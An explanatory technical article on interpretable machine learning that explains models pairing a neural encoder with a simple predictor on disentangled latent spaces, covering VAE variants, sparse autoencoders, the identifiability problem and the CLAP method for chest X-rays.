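# Simple predictors on disentangled latent spaces: tracing predictions to interpretable features

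## What the two-part design is and why it was proposed

A simple predictor on a disentangled latent space is a machine-learning model with two parts. A large neural network, the encoder, turns a complicated input such as an image into a short list of numbers. A much smaller model, the predictor, then computes the answer using only those numbers. Researchers hope that each number will represent something a person recognises, so that people can see why the model gave its answer by reading the list and redoing the small calculation by hand.

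In *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders*, Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) built a two-part model for chest X-rays. The encoder turns an X-ray into a few numbers, including one the researchers named "heart shape" and another they named "lung shape". The predictor multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the products to get a score for a disease, such as lung infiltration (dense material in the lungs). In a made-up example, a patient has a lung-shape value of 2.0 with a weight of 0.9, and a heart-shape value of 0.5 with a weight of 0.4. The products are 1.8 and 0.2, so the score is 2.0, and lung shape accounts for 90% of it. A doctor can check that sum and consider whether it makes medical sense for lung shape to matter so much. The weights are the same for every patient, so they show what counts towards the disease in general,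 while the products show how each feature contributed to this patient's score.

The model is ŷ = h(e(x)), where x is the input, e the encoder, h the predictor and ŷ the output. The encoder's output z = e(x) is a vector (z₁, …, zₖ), and each zᵢ is called a latent dimension because nobody measured it directly. With a linear predictor, ŷ = b + w₁z₁ + … + wₖzₖ, where the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The predictor could instead be a small decision tree, which applies a short series of yes-or-no tests to the zᵢ. A factor is a property that varies across the data and helps to generate it, such as heart shape or scanner type. Scanner type changes the image but should not affect the diagnosis.

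In a disentangled latent space, each dimension carries only one factor. *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (Whitney, 2016) gives the example of videos of a room. Flipping the light switch changes every pixel, but it changes only one dimension of a representation that has a dimension for whether the lights are on. If sunlight also varies independently, it should have its own dimension. Ordinary deep networks often lack this property. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reproduces an example of a unit in a standard image network that responds strongly to both dining tables and Greek-style buildings, which makes it hard to name the concept the unit represents. The paper expresses disentanglement as an equation for each concept. For lamps, the signal that passes through the lamp dimension must equal the signal about lamps in the whole layer, so no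 information about lamps can reach the output through the dimension for beds.

### Why not use a simple model, or explain a deep one?

Fitting the weighted sum directly to pixels, without an encoder, works badly for most image tasks. A single pixel means very little, and the things a radiologist cares about are complicated functions of thousands of pixels. If a patient with an enlarged heart stands slightly further to the left, the pixel values around the heart's outline all change, but the heart is still enlarged. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, thought it hopeless to rely on linear and other simple models for vision or language without first giving them suitable features. Deep networks find such features by themselves, but nobody can follow their calculations. Chakraborty, Calo and Wen (2022), in *Using Disentangled Learning to Train an Interpretable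 Deep Learning Model*, a patent application from IBM, say their design should resolve this dilemma, in which simple models are interpretable but perform poorly on difficult data, while deep models perform well but are hard to interpret.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, disputes that the dilemma is general and calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She draws partly on her work on a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York City, where the competing algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. Her strongest evidence, though, concerns structured data, meaning tables whose columns (age, number of previous arrests) already mean something. Rudin and her co-authors grant that neural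 networks currently have the advantage on raw data such as images, but argue that these networks can become more interpretable without losing accuracy.

The appeal of the two-part design seems clearest by comparison with tabular data. The encoder is meant to turn an image into something like a row of a table, and simple models already do well on tables. But learned columns may not be as good as the ones people define themselves, and results on ordinary tables can't show whether they are.

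The main alternative is to leave the deep network as it is and apply a separate method after training to explain it. This post-hoc explanation might be a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect the output, or a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network's predictions. Such explanations may not be faithful. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the whole model based its prediction on, and in a two-part model that includes the encoder.

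Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations fall short of this for several reasons. A surrogate that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary, so a surrogate must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the network 90% of the time, it is wrong for one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which. More seriously, a surrogate can agree on nearly every prediction and still use different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. But race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so the approximation could fit well even if COMPAS made no use of race beyond those correlations. Saliency maps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not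 how it uses them. In one of Rudin's illustrations, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on the same photograph of a dog.

The 90% argument applies to surrogates presented as substitutes for the model, and is weaker against summaries that people treat as only partial. Rudin herself would be content to call these "summaries of predictions". The argument about different features is harder to answer, because a surrogate could match all of the model's outputs and still use different features. Experiments also give the general worry some support. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) cites tests by Adebayo and colleagues on guided backpropagation, a method for making saliency maps. The maps didn't depend on the parameters of the network's higher layers or on the labels of the images, so they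 can't be a full account of what the network learned. Taeb and colleagues point out that when a medical expert finds a post-hoc explanation unreasonable, the expert can't tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault.

Rudin proposes building models that are interpretable by construction, meaning simple or constrained enough that the model is its own explanation. To predict reoffending, she offers a list of three if-then rules that use only age, sex and previous offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She concedes that such models take more effort to build, because they require domain expertise and often involve hard optimisation problems, but she thinks the effort is worthwhile when the stakes are high.

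In ŷ = h(e(x)), this case applies well to the predictor h but not to the encoder e, which is still a deep network that no one can follow. Chakraborty and colleagues say that their model needs no external explainer, but they also say, more carefully, that its output is explainable in terms of the features the encoder extracts. Rudin and colleagues distinguish fully interpretable models, whose entire calculation a person can understand, from partially interpretable ones, and they generally prefer fully interpretable models for tabular data. The two-part design is partially interpretable at best. That may be the most one can reasonably ask for with images, but it is a weaker property than the one Rudin defends with her three rules.

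### A calculation one can follow, on inputs that mean something

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes two properties that could make the human-readable part of the design interpretable and that are easy to confuse. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation, as when a node in a decision tree picks out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these criteria, and limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

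Lipton argues that no family of models has these properties automatically. A linear model with thousands of inputs isn't simulatable, and one with heavily engineered inputs isn't decomposable, however few inputs it has. He adds that linear models often need heavy feature engineering to match the accuracy of deep networks, so they may lose the property that made them attractive. This problem applies directly to the two-part design, because an encoder's outputs are about as heavily engineered as features can be.

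The design therefore needs both a short list of meaningful dimensions and a low-complexity predictor, one small enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. If the encoder produces four dimensions and nobody knows what they represent, the sum is easy to do, but a doctor learns nothing useful from being told that dimension 3 contributed 1.8. If it produces 5,000 accurately named dimensions and the predictor uses all of them, each term makes sense, but there are too many for anyone to follow the whole calculation.

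Some people use "low-complexity" more loosely. Chakraborty and colleagues include random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which may combine the outputs of hundreds of trees. A forest of that size fails Lipton's test of simulatability even if every input has a clear name.

Good names don't make the weights self-explanatory either, because the meaning of a weight depends partly on which other dimensions are in the sum. In Lipton's example of a flu risk model, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

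### Where the design came from

Researchers proposed separating factors before they proposed using them as explanations. Bengio and colleagues wanted robust features that would be useful for many tasks. Because it is hard to know in advance what a later task will need, they recommended disentangling as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as practical. They also observed that putting a linear predictor on top of a learned representation assumes that the factors relate to each other in simple ways. In 2017 Higgins and colleagues introduced the β-VAE, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input under a penalty that favours putting separate factors in separate dimensions. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) followed up on this work. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's self-explaining neural networks (2018) joined learned concepts to a simple predictor.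 Koh and colleagues published the concept bottleneck model in 2020, and that December IBM filed its patent application, which combines a β-VAE with a low-complexity predictor. Since 2024 researchers have also trained simple classifiers on features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite another model's internal activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary.

The closely related concept bottleneck model has the same two steps, from input to concepts and from concepts to output, but its developers train the dimensions on human labels. For a model that detects arthritis in X-rays, doctors would choose concepts such as bone spurs and joint shape and label images for them. Each dimension therefore has a name from the start, and a user who sees a wrong concept value can correct it and see how the prediction changes.

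The drawbacks of labels motivate the unsupervised version. Labeling takes experts' time, and experts can only label what they already know about. In materials science, for example, the geometric patterns that determine a material's properties generally have no agreed definitions yet. Even in medicine, the set of labeled concepts can be incomplete. Rudin and colleagues report that the recorded attributes in one dataset of skin lesions may have lacked the key concept that a model used to identify malignant ones. They also warn that a network can predict every concept correctly while the concept dimensions stay correlated, so dimensions named by labels are not necessarily disentangled.

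The approach has had modest uptake in brain imaging, where researchers might be expected to want it. Munroe and colleagues found 75 studies that applied interpretable deep learning in this field, and they list eight under disentangled latent spaces. Five of those generated images, and the other three predicted a disease or brain age.

### What the design takes for granted

The X-ray example depends on the dimensions being named accurately. In the version without concept labels, a person names each dimension by looking at how the decoded image changes with its value, and that person could be wrong or could describe only part of what changes. A dimension may also have no good name. Whitney imagines a model of stock prices whose best single dimension blends public opinion, consumer confidence and the chance of a rise in interest rates. Such a dimension could be an independent factor and still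 be hard to interpret.

The design also assumes that a simple predictor is enough. Taeb and colleagues explicitly assume in their theory that the best possible classifier on the true factors belongs to the simple family they chose. That might well hold for heart and lung shape, but it is less plausible where factors interact. For instance, an enlarged heart might matter only in patients whose lungs look normal, and a plain weighted sum has no term for that interaction.

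The weighted sum shows exactly how the model got from z to the score, but a doctor wants to know how it got there from the X-ray, which also depends on the encoder. Rudin describes a case in which Zech and colleagues found that their network was using the word "portable" printed on some X-rays, which reflects the equipment rather than the patient's chest. She argues that the problem would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model. In a two-part model, whether anyone notices depends on which dimension encodes the word. If "portable" has its own dimension, a large weight on it would reveal the problem. If it instead affects the dimension called "lung shape", the weighted sum is still correct, but the doctor could wrongly conclude that the patient's lungs explain the score.

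## How the encoder is trained

What the encoder learns determines whether the word "portable" gets its own dimension or is mixed into the "lung shape" dimension. Without concept labels, researchers can't directly specify what it should learn, so most encoders of this kind learn by compression. A second network, the decoder, rebuilds the image from the encoder's numbers, and training adjusts both networks to make the reconstruction more accurate. Accurate reconstruction alone doesn't require separate factors to be in separate dimensions, so researchers add noise and penalties meant to encourage this.

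### The variational autoencoder

The usual starting point is the variational autoencoder (VAE). For each image x, the encoder outputs a bell curve (a Gaussian) for each latent dimension, with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. The training program then draws a random value from each curve, zᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢε, where ε is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The decoder turns these values into an image, and the program compares it with the original. Training maximises

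E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The reconstruction term, E[log p(x|z)], is the average log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original image, so it is higher for better copies. The KL term, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's curves for this image, q(z|x), are from a fixed reference distribution called the prior, p(z). The prior is normally a Gaussian with independent dimensions, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

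With Gaussians, the KL term for one dimension is ½(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − ln σᵢ² − 1). If the encoder outputs a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every image, the term is zero, but the decoder receives only noise from that dimension. If the encoder outputs a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for some X-ray, the term is about 2.3 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). The KL term therefore penalizes the encoder for passing information to the decoder. After training, the random draw is no longer needed, and the means can serve as the encoder's output e(x).

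The β-VAE multiplies that price by a number β, usually greater than 1:

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

*Beta-VAE*, the 2017 paper by Higgins and colleagues, describes β as balancing the capacity and independence of the latent dimensions against reconstruction accuracy. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* illustrates the effect with pictures of a blurry dot on a black canvas that differ only in the dot's horizontal and vertical position. A standard VAE spread these two factors over four dimensions, and in places a small change in one dimension made the dot jump or produced two dots. A β-VAE with β = 150 used two dimensions, and the dot moved smoothly as either one changed.

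According to the paper, a heavier penalty on information makes the encoder's curves broader, so the curves for different images overlap and the decoder often receives values that could have come from another image. These mix-ups do the least damage if images with similar values look alike, which explains why the dot moved smoothly. The penalty also separates the factors because some matter more for reconstruction than others. Drawing a shape a few pixels out of place damages the copy much more than getting its size slightly wrong, so the encoder does better if it encodes position more precisely than size. But it sets one noise level per dimension and can't link the noise between dimensions, so it can only give position and size different precision by putting them in different dimensions.

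The researchers tested part of this account on dSprites, a set of simple white shapes that vary in position, size, shape and rotation. They gave a simplified model the true factors and limited how much information it could pass on. Below about 5 nats, it kept only position. It added size at around 6 nats, followed by shape and rotation, and by 23.8 nats its reconstructions were good. This supports the claim about the order in which factors become worth encoding. The test doesn't show that a β-VAE would find these factors, because the model was given them. The explanation also seems incomplete for horizontal and vertical position, which the team's full model separated even though they matter equally for reconstruction and always received equal capacity.

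Better separation reduces image quality. Sikka, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE*, proved that raising β never improves the reconstruction term of a fully optimised model. They also argue that inference of the underlying factors is generally most accurate at some finite β, and found this numerically in a simple linear model. One reason is that the penalty favours dimensions that are independent given the image, which is different from being independent across the dataset. Suppose that a ball's size and its distance from the camera are unrelated across a set of photographs. In any one photograph, a ball that fills a hundred pixels is either small and near or large and far, so knowing one tells you about the other. A large β discourages the encoder from representing that link.

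### Penalising dependence more directly

Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, traced the loss of image quality to a particular part of the KL term. Averaged over the dataset, the term splits into two pieces:

average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

I(x; z) is the amount of information the latent dimensions carry about the image. The other term compares the prior with q(z), the distribution of latent values across all images, and reducing it pushes the dimensions towards independence. The β-VAE penalises both terms more heavily, though only the push towards independence is clearly useful for disentangling.

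Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE therefore keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts a separate penalty, γ · KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁)q(z₂)…q(zₖ)). This divergence, called the total correlation, is zero exactly when the dimensions are statistically independent across the dataset. Calculating it directly would take too much computation, because q(z) combines the curves for every image, so FactorVAE estimates it with an extra network called a discriminator. FactorVAE shuffles the values in each latent dimension separately across a batch of images, so that one image's value for "heart shape" is paired with another image's value for "lung shape". The discriminator learns to tell the real combinations from the shuffled ones. The harder they are to tell apart, the closer the dimensions are to independent and the smaller the penalty.

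Kim and Mnih report better disentanglement than the β-VAE at the same reconstruction quality. But they describe low total correlation as "necessary but not sufficient", since dimensions containing only noise would have a total correlation of zero. Researchers have since proved that penalties of this kind can't guarantee that an encoder finds the right factors without further assumptions. The penalty may even be harmful if the real factors are correlated. If patients with enlarged hearts also tend to have abnormal lungs, an encoder that recovered both accurately would produce correlated dimensions, which FactorVAE would penalise. Kim and Mnih acknowledge that their definition of disentanglement suits synthetic data better than most realistic datasets.

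Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) independently arrived at the same penalty in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*. They split the KL term into the information about the image, the total correlation, and the distance of each dimension from its prior. Their β-TCVAE multiplies only the total correlation by β, which makes its objective identical to FactorVAE's with γ = β − 1. Unlike FactorVAE, it estimates the total correlation from each batch with a weighted formula, which is biased but needs no discriminator. They also found that removing the penalty on information altogether made no significant difference. It therefore seems that the ordinary VAE penalty on information is fairly harmless and that the damage comes from multiplying it.

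*Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, 2017) introduced the DIP-VAE, which needs less computation. It adds a penalty that pushes the covariance of every pair of dimensions towards 0 and the variance of each dimension towards 1. Covariance measures the tendency of two dimensions to rise and fall together in a straight-line relationship. DIP-VAE-I applies the penalty to the encoder's means, and DIP-VAE-II applies it to the sampled values. When there are more dimensions than factors, DIP-VAE-I may split one factor across several dimensions because it keeps every dimension's mean varying, whereas DIP-VAE-II can let the spare dimensions fill up with noise.

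*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) relates this approach to the total correlation penalty, but DIP-VAE differs in trying to match a fixed independent prior. It can also miss dependence that the total correlation penalty would detect. If z₁ is symmetric around zero and z₂ = z₁², their covariance is zero even though z₁ completely determines z₂. However, DIP-VAE doesn't need the extra network, and Kumar and colleagues report that its generated images match a standard VAE's in quality and are much better than a β-VAE's.

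*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* proposes changing the penalty during training instead, an approach often described as annealing the capacity. The new objective is

E[log p(x|z)] − γ · |KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − C|,

where C is a target for the amount of information, and γ, set to 1,000, is large enough to keep the KL term close to it. On a coloured version of dSprites, C rose steadily from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps. Early on there was only room for position. As C grew, other factors became worth encoding, and the model could put them in unused dimensions without disturbing those it had already learned. A β-VAE keeps the same heavy price to the end, while here the final model has enough capacity for good copies.

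Five of the model's ten dimensions encoded vertical position, horizontal position, size, shape and rotation, three encoded colour, and two did nothing. The copies were hard to tell from the originals by eye. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is pictures, not disentanglement scores. The method also needs a suitable final value for C, and the researchers used 50 nats for photographs of faces.

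### Attaching the predictor

The simplest way to add a predictor is to train the encoder first, freeze it, and fit the predictor on the encoder's outputs. The encoder can then learn from unlabelled images, and only the predictor needs labelled cases. Because the labels never change the encoder, the same named dimensions can be used for several tasks.

Thiagarajan, Sattigeri and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Healthcare AI*, fitted several predictors to the same ten DIP-VAE dimensions, using 10,015 images of skin lesions from seven disease categories. Logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, reached an accuracy of 0.667, compared with 0.677 for a standard deep network, 0.687 for gradient-boosted trees and 0.703 for random forests. Their own method, which trains two five-layer networks to predict a range of scores for each disease, reached 0.739. The linear model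 was only one percentage point behind the standard deep network, but seven behind the best method. Because all five predictors used the same ten dimensions, the comparison can't measure how much diagnostic information the encoder had discarded.

A VAE encoder learns to keep whatever helps most to rebuild the image. A small lesion may occupy so few pixels that leaving it out barely affects the reconstruction, even if the diagnosis depends on it. If the frozen encoder leaves the lesion out, no predictor that uses only the encoder's output can recover it.

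The alternative is to train the encoder, decoder and predictor together, so that errors on the task also change the encoder. Chakraborty and colleagues do this in their IBM patent application, whose objective adds a task loss to the β-VAE:

L = E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) + λ · Loss(y, F(y|z)).

Here y is the correct label, F is the predictor, and λ sets the weight given to the task. The printed formula adds the loss to the β-VAE objective, which training maximises, so it would reward wrong predictions. The inventors presumably meant to subtract the loss.

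They report three settings, each after 200 passes through the training data:

| λ | Accuracy | Reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 149.4 |
| 50 | 99.1% | 126.15 |
| 100 | 99.5% | 125.27 |

The jump in accuracy from 6% to 99.1% probably isn't strong evidence that supervision improves the latent space. When λ = 0, the objective has no task loss, so nothing trains the predictor, and its weights would stay at their arbitrary starting values however good the encoder was. Random guessing would beat 6% on any task with 16 or fewer equally common classes. A fairer baseline would freeze the λ = 0 encoder and then fit a predictor to it, as Thiagarajan and colleagues did with their own encoder. The application doesn't report this comparison, the task, the value of β or the number of runs behind the accuracies.

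The fall in reconstruction loss is more interesting, because a second goal might be expected to compete with the first. The labels may have led the encoder to send more information through the latent dimensions, despite the KL penalty, and the decoder may have been able to use some of it. If both models were fully optimised with the same β, the drop of 23.25 between λ = 0 and λ = 50 would require the KL term to rise by at least 23.25/β. The application includes no KL values to check this against, and the drop could also come from incomplete training or chance variation between runs.

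Chakraborty and colleagues also compare traversals, in which they change one dimension at a time and decode the result. They count four dimensions with a recognisable meaning at λ = 0 and seven at λ = 50. In a separate comparison on 737,280 images of simple shapes, they found horizontal position, vertical position and size easier to recognise in the supervised model. These are judgements by eye, and they don't rule out the main worry about joint training, that the encoder can store information about the answer in dimensions whose names don't reflect it.

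The US document from 2022 is a published application. Its Chinese counterpart, *Training interpretable deep learning models using disentanglement learning* (Chakraboti, Calo and Wen, 2026), spells Chakraborty differently and has a number ending in B, which normally marks a granted patent. Its main claim is narrower than the American one because it requires image input and a low-complexity predictor. The accuracy figures have probably not been independently checked, since patent examiners don't normally rerun experiments and the inventors don't appear to have published a paper on them.

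### Sparse autoencoders

For large language models, researchers often use a different encoder, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, review 138 studies of SAEs in language processing. An SAE takes the language model's activations for a text, a long vector h, and turns them into a vector of features, z. It then rebuilds the activations as b + Dz, where b is a constant vector and each column of D is the direction in activation space that belongs to one feature. A common objective, this time one to minimise, is

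E[‖h − b − Dz‖² + λ · Ω(z)].

The squared distance measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activations. Ω(z) is a penalty that favours sparsity, meaning that most features are exactly zero for any given input, and λ is its weight. A simple choice for Ω is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the features. It also shrinks the features that should be active, because the penalty grows with their size. TopK SAEs avoid this by keeping only the K largest features for each input, while JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold and set features below it to zero.

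A VAE for simple images might have ten dimensions, while an SAE can have many thousands, partly because they have to represent different kinds of factors. Every shape in dSprites has a position and a size, so the dimensions that encode them are informative for every image. Text can involve a huge number of topics and grammatical patterns, but any one sentence involves only a few. A dictionary that covered them all would need a great many entries, and nearly all would be unused for any given sentence.

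The penalties suit these different situations. A VAE incurs a KL penalty whenever it encodes that something is absent. If a dimension does this with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty is about 1.8 nats. A thousand such dimensions would add about 1,800 nats, compared with the 25 nats that were enough for the whole coloured dSprites model. In an SAE, a feature at zero adds no penalty and no noise. Sparsity also makes a linear predictor's individual scores easier to follow, because if only 20 of 5,000 features are active for a text, only those 20 can contribute to its score.

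The SAE objective doesn't require features to be independent, and it doesn't directly reward meaningful ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that recovering the true underlying structure is separate from achieving reconstruction and sparsity. In one synthetic experiment they describe, with 128 known features, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them when K was 20 but only 23.4% when K was 50. With a real language model, nobody knows the right K in advance.

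A feature value of zero can also mislead. In what researchers call absorption, a specialised feature activates in place of a broader one on some inputs that fit both. For example, an SAE's animal feature might stay at zero when the text mentions a snake, because a separate snake feature already carries that information. Someone reading the predictor's contributions could then conclude that the text had nothing to do with animals.

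## When the encoder can recover the true factors

An encoder can rebuild its inputs perfectly, keep its dimensions independent, and still fail to separate the factors. Suppose that two factors, lung shape s₁ and heart shape s₂, generate a set of images. The factors are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The correct score for some disease is 2s₁, so heart shape has no effect on it. Encoder A returns the two factors themselves. Encoder B returns two mixtures of them:

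z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and z₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2.

On a graph of lung shape against heart shape, B's axes are A's axes turned by 45 degrees. B's dimensions are also independent standard normals, and its decoder can undo the mixing before generating the image, so B reconstructs the images as well as A does. The predictor's weights are (2, 0) on A and about (1.41, 1.41) on B, and the two models give every patient the same score.

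A and B explain the score differently. For a patient with s = (1, −1), A's values are 1 and −1, so lung shape contributes 2 and heart shape contributes nothing. B's values are 0 and 1.41, so its second dimension, a mixture of the two factors, contributes the whole score. For a patient with s = (1, 1), A's contributions stay the same, but B's first dimension contributes the whole score. A doctor reading B's contributions would think the two patients had the same score for different reasons, when only lung shape affects either score.

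Several of the penalties used in training are the same for A and B. The total correlation is zero for both, so FactorVAE's penalty doesn't favor A. Neither does DIP-VAE's, since both encoders have uncorrelated dimensions with variance 1. A β-VAE's objective might favor A if lung shape affects more pixels than heart shape does, because the two factors then need different amounts of noise, which B can't provide. If the two factors matter equally for reconstruction, the KL term is the same for both encoders.

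The missing property is identifiability, which means that the data and the model's assumptions determine the latent dimensions up to reordering and rescaling. Swapping two dimensions or doubling the scale of one is harmless, because the predictor's weights can adjust and each contribution still belongs to one factor.

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that the problem is general. For any two or more independent factors z whose joint distribution has a density, there are infinitely many functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although each new factor depends on all of the old ones. With a suitable decoder, the new factors generate the same images with the same frequencies. An unsupervised method has access only to the images,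 so it can't determine which set of factors produced them. If the dimensions it learns match one set, they must mix the factors of the other. Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), explains that this happens because every partial derivative of f is non-zero, so a change in one factor of the first set changes every factor of the second.

The theorem doesn't require the factors to be Gaussian. For example, two independent factors might be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with values of 0.84 and 0.16 for one image. Transforming each factor to follow a standard normal distribution turns these values into about 1 and −1. Mixing them as encoder B does gives 0 and 1.41, and reversing the transformation gives 0.5 and 0.92. Across the dataset, the new factors are again independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, but each is a mixture of the original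 two.

More data doesn't help, because even infinitely many images are compatible with both sets of factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, a 2020 follow-up, contrasts this with supervised learning, where even a simple nearest-neighbour classifier approaches the best possible answer as the data grow.

The theorem rules out a method that works on every possible dataset without further assumptions, but a method could still succeed on a particular kind of data, as Locatello and colleagues say. Real images may have a structure that makes the true factors easier for a network to learn than any mixture of them. The method then needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, and the bias has to suit the data. The β-VAE's separate noise levels are one such bias. The paper's large benchmark gives little reason to expect common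 methods to have the right biases by default.

The proof covers only independent factors, though *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* expects a similar result for dependent ones. Encoder B predicts exactly as well as encoder A, so testing the predictions would not reveal that the explanation was wrong.

### Extra information that can rule out a mixture

Researchers have found several kinds of extra information that can separate A from B. Each works only if the information has the right structure.

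The best-known option is an auxiliary variable, something recorded with each image that affects the distribution of the factors. Khemakhem and colleagues proved in 2020 that such a variable can make the factors identifiable. Suppose a hospital records which of two groups each patient belongs to. In the first group both factors have variance 1, while in the second lung shape has variance 4 and heart shape has variance 2. The factors are independent within each group, so A's dimensions are too. B's dimensions are independent in the first group, but in the second they have a covariance of (4 − 2)/2 = 1, a correlation of one third. A model that requires independence within each group therefore rules out B.

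This depends on the variances changing by different proportions. If both were 4 in the second group, B's dimensions would be independent there as well. With Gaussian factors, groups that differ only in their averages don't help either. The variable may also need many values. Taeb and colleagues report that, for Gaussian factors, the theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues requires at least 2k, where k is the number of latent dimensions, so an encoder with ten dimensions would need at least 20 groups.

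Pairs of images that share some factors can serve the same purpose. For example, two X-rays of one patient might be taken before and after a treatment that changes only the lungs. Only one of A's dimensions changes between the two images, whereas both of B's do. Training can therefore favour encoders in which few dimensions change within a pair. However, someone has to find such pairs, and the pairs have to differ in a variety of ways. If heart and lung shape always changed together, training on the pairs wouldn't separate them.

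The most direct solution is to label the factors in a small number of images. If a radiologist measured lung shape on a hundred images, researchers could train the encoder to match the measurements, or could train many encoders without labels and keep the one that matched best. Either way, A would beat B. But this again requires experts who know what the factors are and can measure them.

Finally, many prediction tasks can identify the factors if each task depends on only a few of them. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle et al., 2023) studies this idea. Predicting the score 2s₁ takes one non-zero weight on A and two on B. Predicting a second score, 3s₂, takes weights of (0, 3) on A and about (2.12, −2.12) on B. Over both tasks, A needs two non-zero weights and B needs four, so a penalty on non-zero weights favours A.

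This route fits the two-part design especially well, because a preference for simple predictors helps find the right encoder. The route fails if the tasks depend on the wrong combinations of factors. For a disease whose score is s₁ + s₂, A needs two weights and B needs only one. If most tasks were like that, the penalty would favour the mixture.

### CLAP, a guarantee for the two-part design

Taeb and colleagues apply the auxiliary-variable idea to the chest X-ray model from the first section, which they call CLAP (Concept Learning and Prediction). The disease labels act as the auxiliary variable, so CLAP needs only the data an ordinary classifier uses. An encoder that takes the label as an input can't be used to predict the label, so CLAP trains two encoders with one decoder.

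In the theory's model, core factors and style factors combine to produce each image. Disease changes some core factors, such as heart and lung shape. Style factors include the patient's build and the type of scanner. For patients with the same label, the core factors are independent Gaussians whose means and variances can differ between labels. The style factors can be correlated with each other, but they must have the same distribution for every label.

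CLAP's prediction encoder receives only the image, and the predictor uses its core dimensions. Trained alone, this encoder could predict as well as possible and still return a linear mixture of the core factors, as B does. The concept encoder receives both the image and the label. Its KL term compares the core dimensions with a Gaussian that differs for each label but always has independent dimensions. The term therefore penalises mixtures that become correlated within a label.

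The shared decoder carries this benefit over to the prediction encoder because it determines which image each set of latent values produces. If raising the first value makes the lungs in the decoder's image larger, both encoders have to use that value for lung size to get accurate copies. After training, only the prediction encoder is needed to classify new images.

The full objective, which training maximises, is

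L = Lₚ + L_c − λρ.

Lₚ is the VAE objective for the prediction encoder, including a term for correct predictions, L_c is the VAE objective for the concept encoder, and λ is the weight on a sparsity penalty ρ. The penalty is needed because nobody knows the number of factors in advance. In their experiments, Taeb and colleagues allowed ten core and 20 style dimensions, more than they needed for the synthetic data. In the theory, ρ counts the dimensions that the model uses. A core dimension adds one to ρ whether the decoder, the predictor, or both use it, so ρ is lower when they share a dimension than when they use one each. In the experiments, Taeb and colleagues replaced the count with the total size of the weights attached to each core dimension, which is easier to optimise.

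The main theorem assumes noise-free images, unlimited data, perfect optimisation, and at least as many latent dimensions as factors. The function from factors to images must be continuous and one-to-one. The variance of every core factor must change between some two label values, the same two for all factors, and each by a different ratio. A weaker version of this condition lets different pairs of labels separate different factors. Finally, the theorem assumes that a simple classifier on the true factors is the best possible one.

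Under these assumptions, the theorem states that the two encoders agree and that CLAP's core dimensions equal the true core factors, up to order and scale. It also states that the predictor is as accurate as the best classifier that uses the whole image. The style dimensions can remain mixed with each other, but this doesn't affect the explanation because the predictor ignores them. In an appendix, Taeb and colleagues extend the result for the concept encoder to noisy images, under a condition on the noise.

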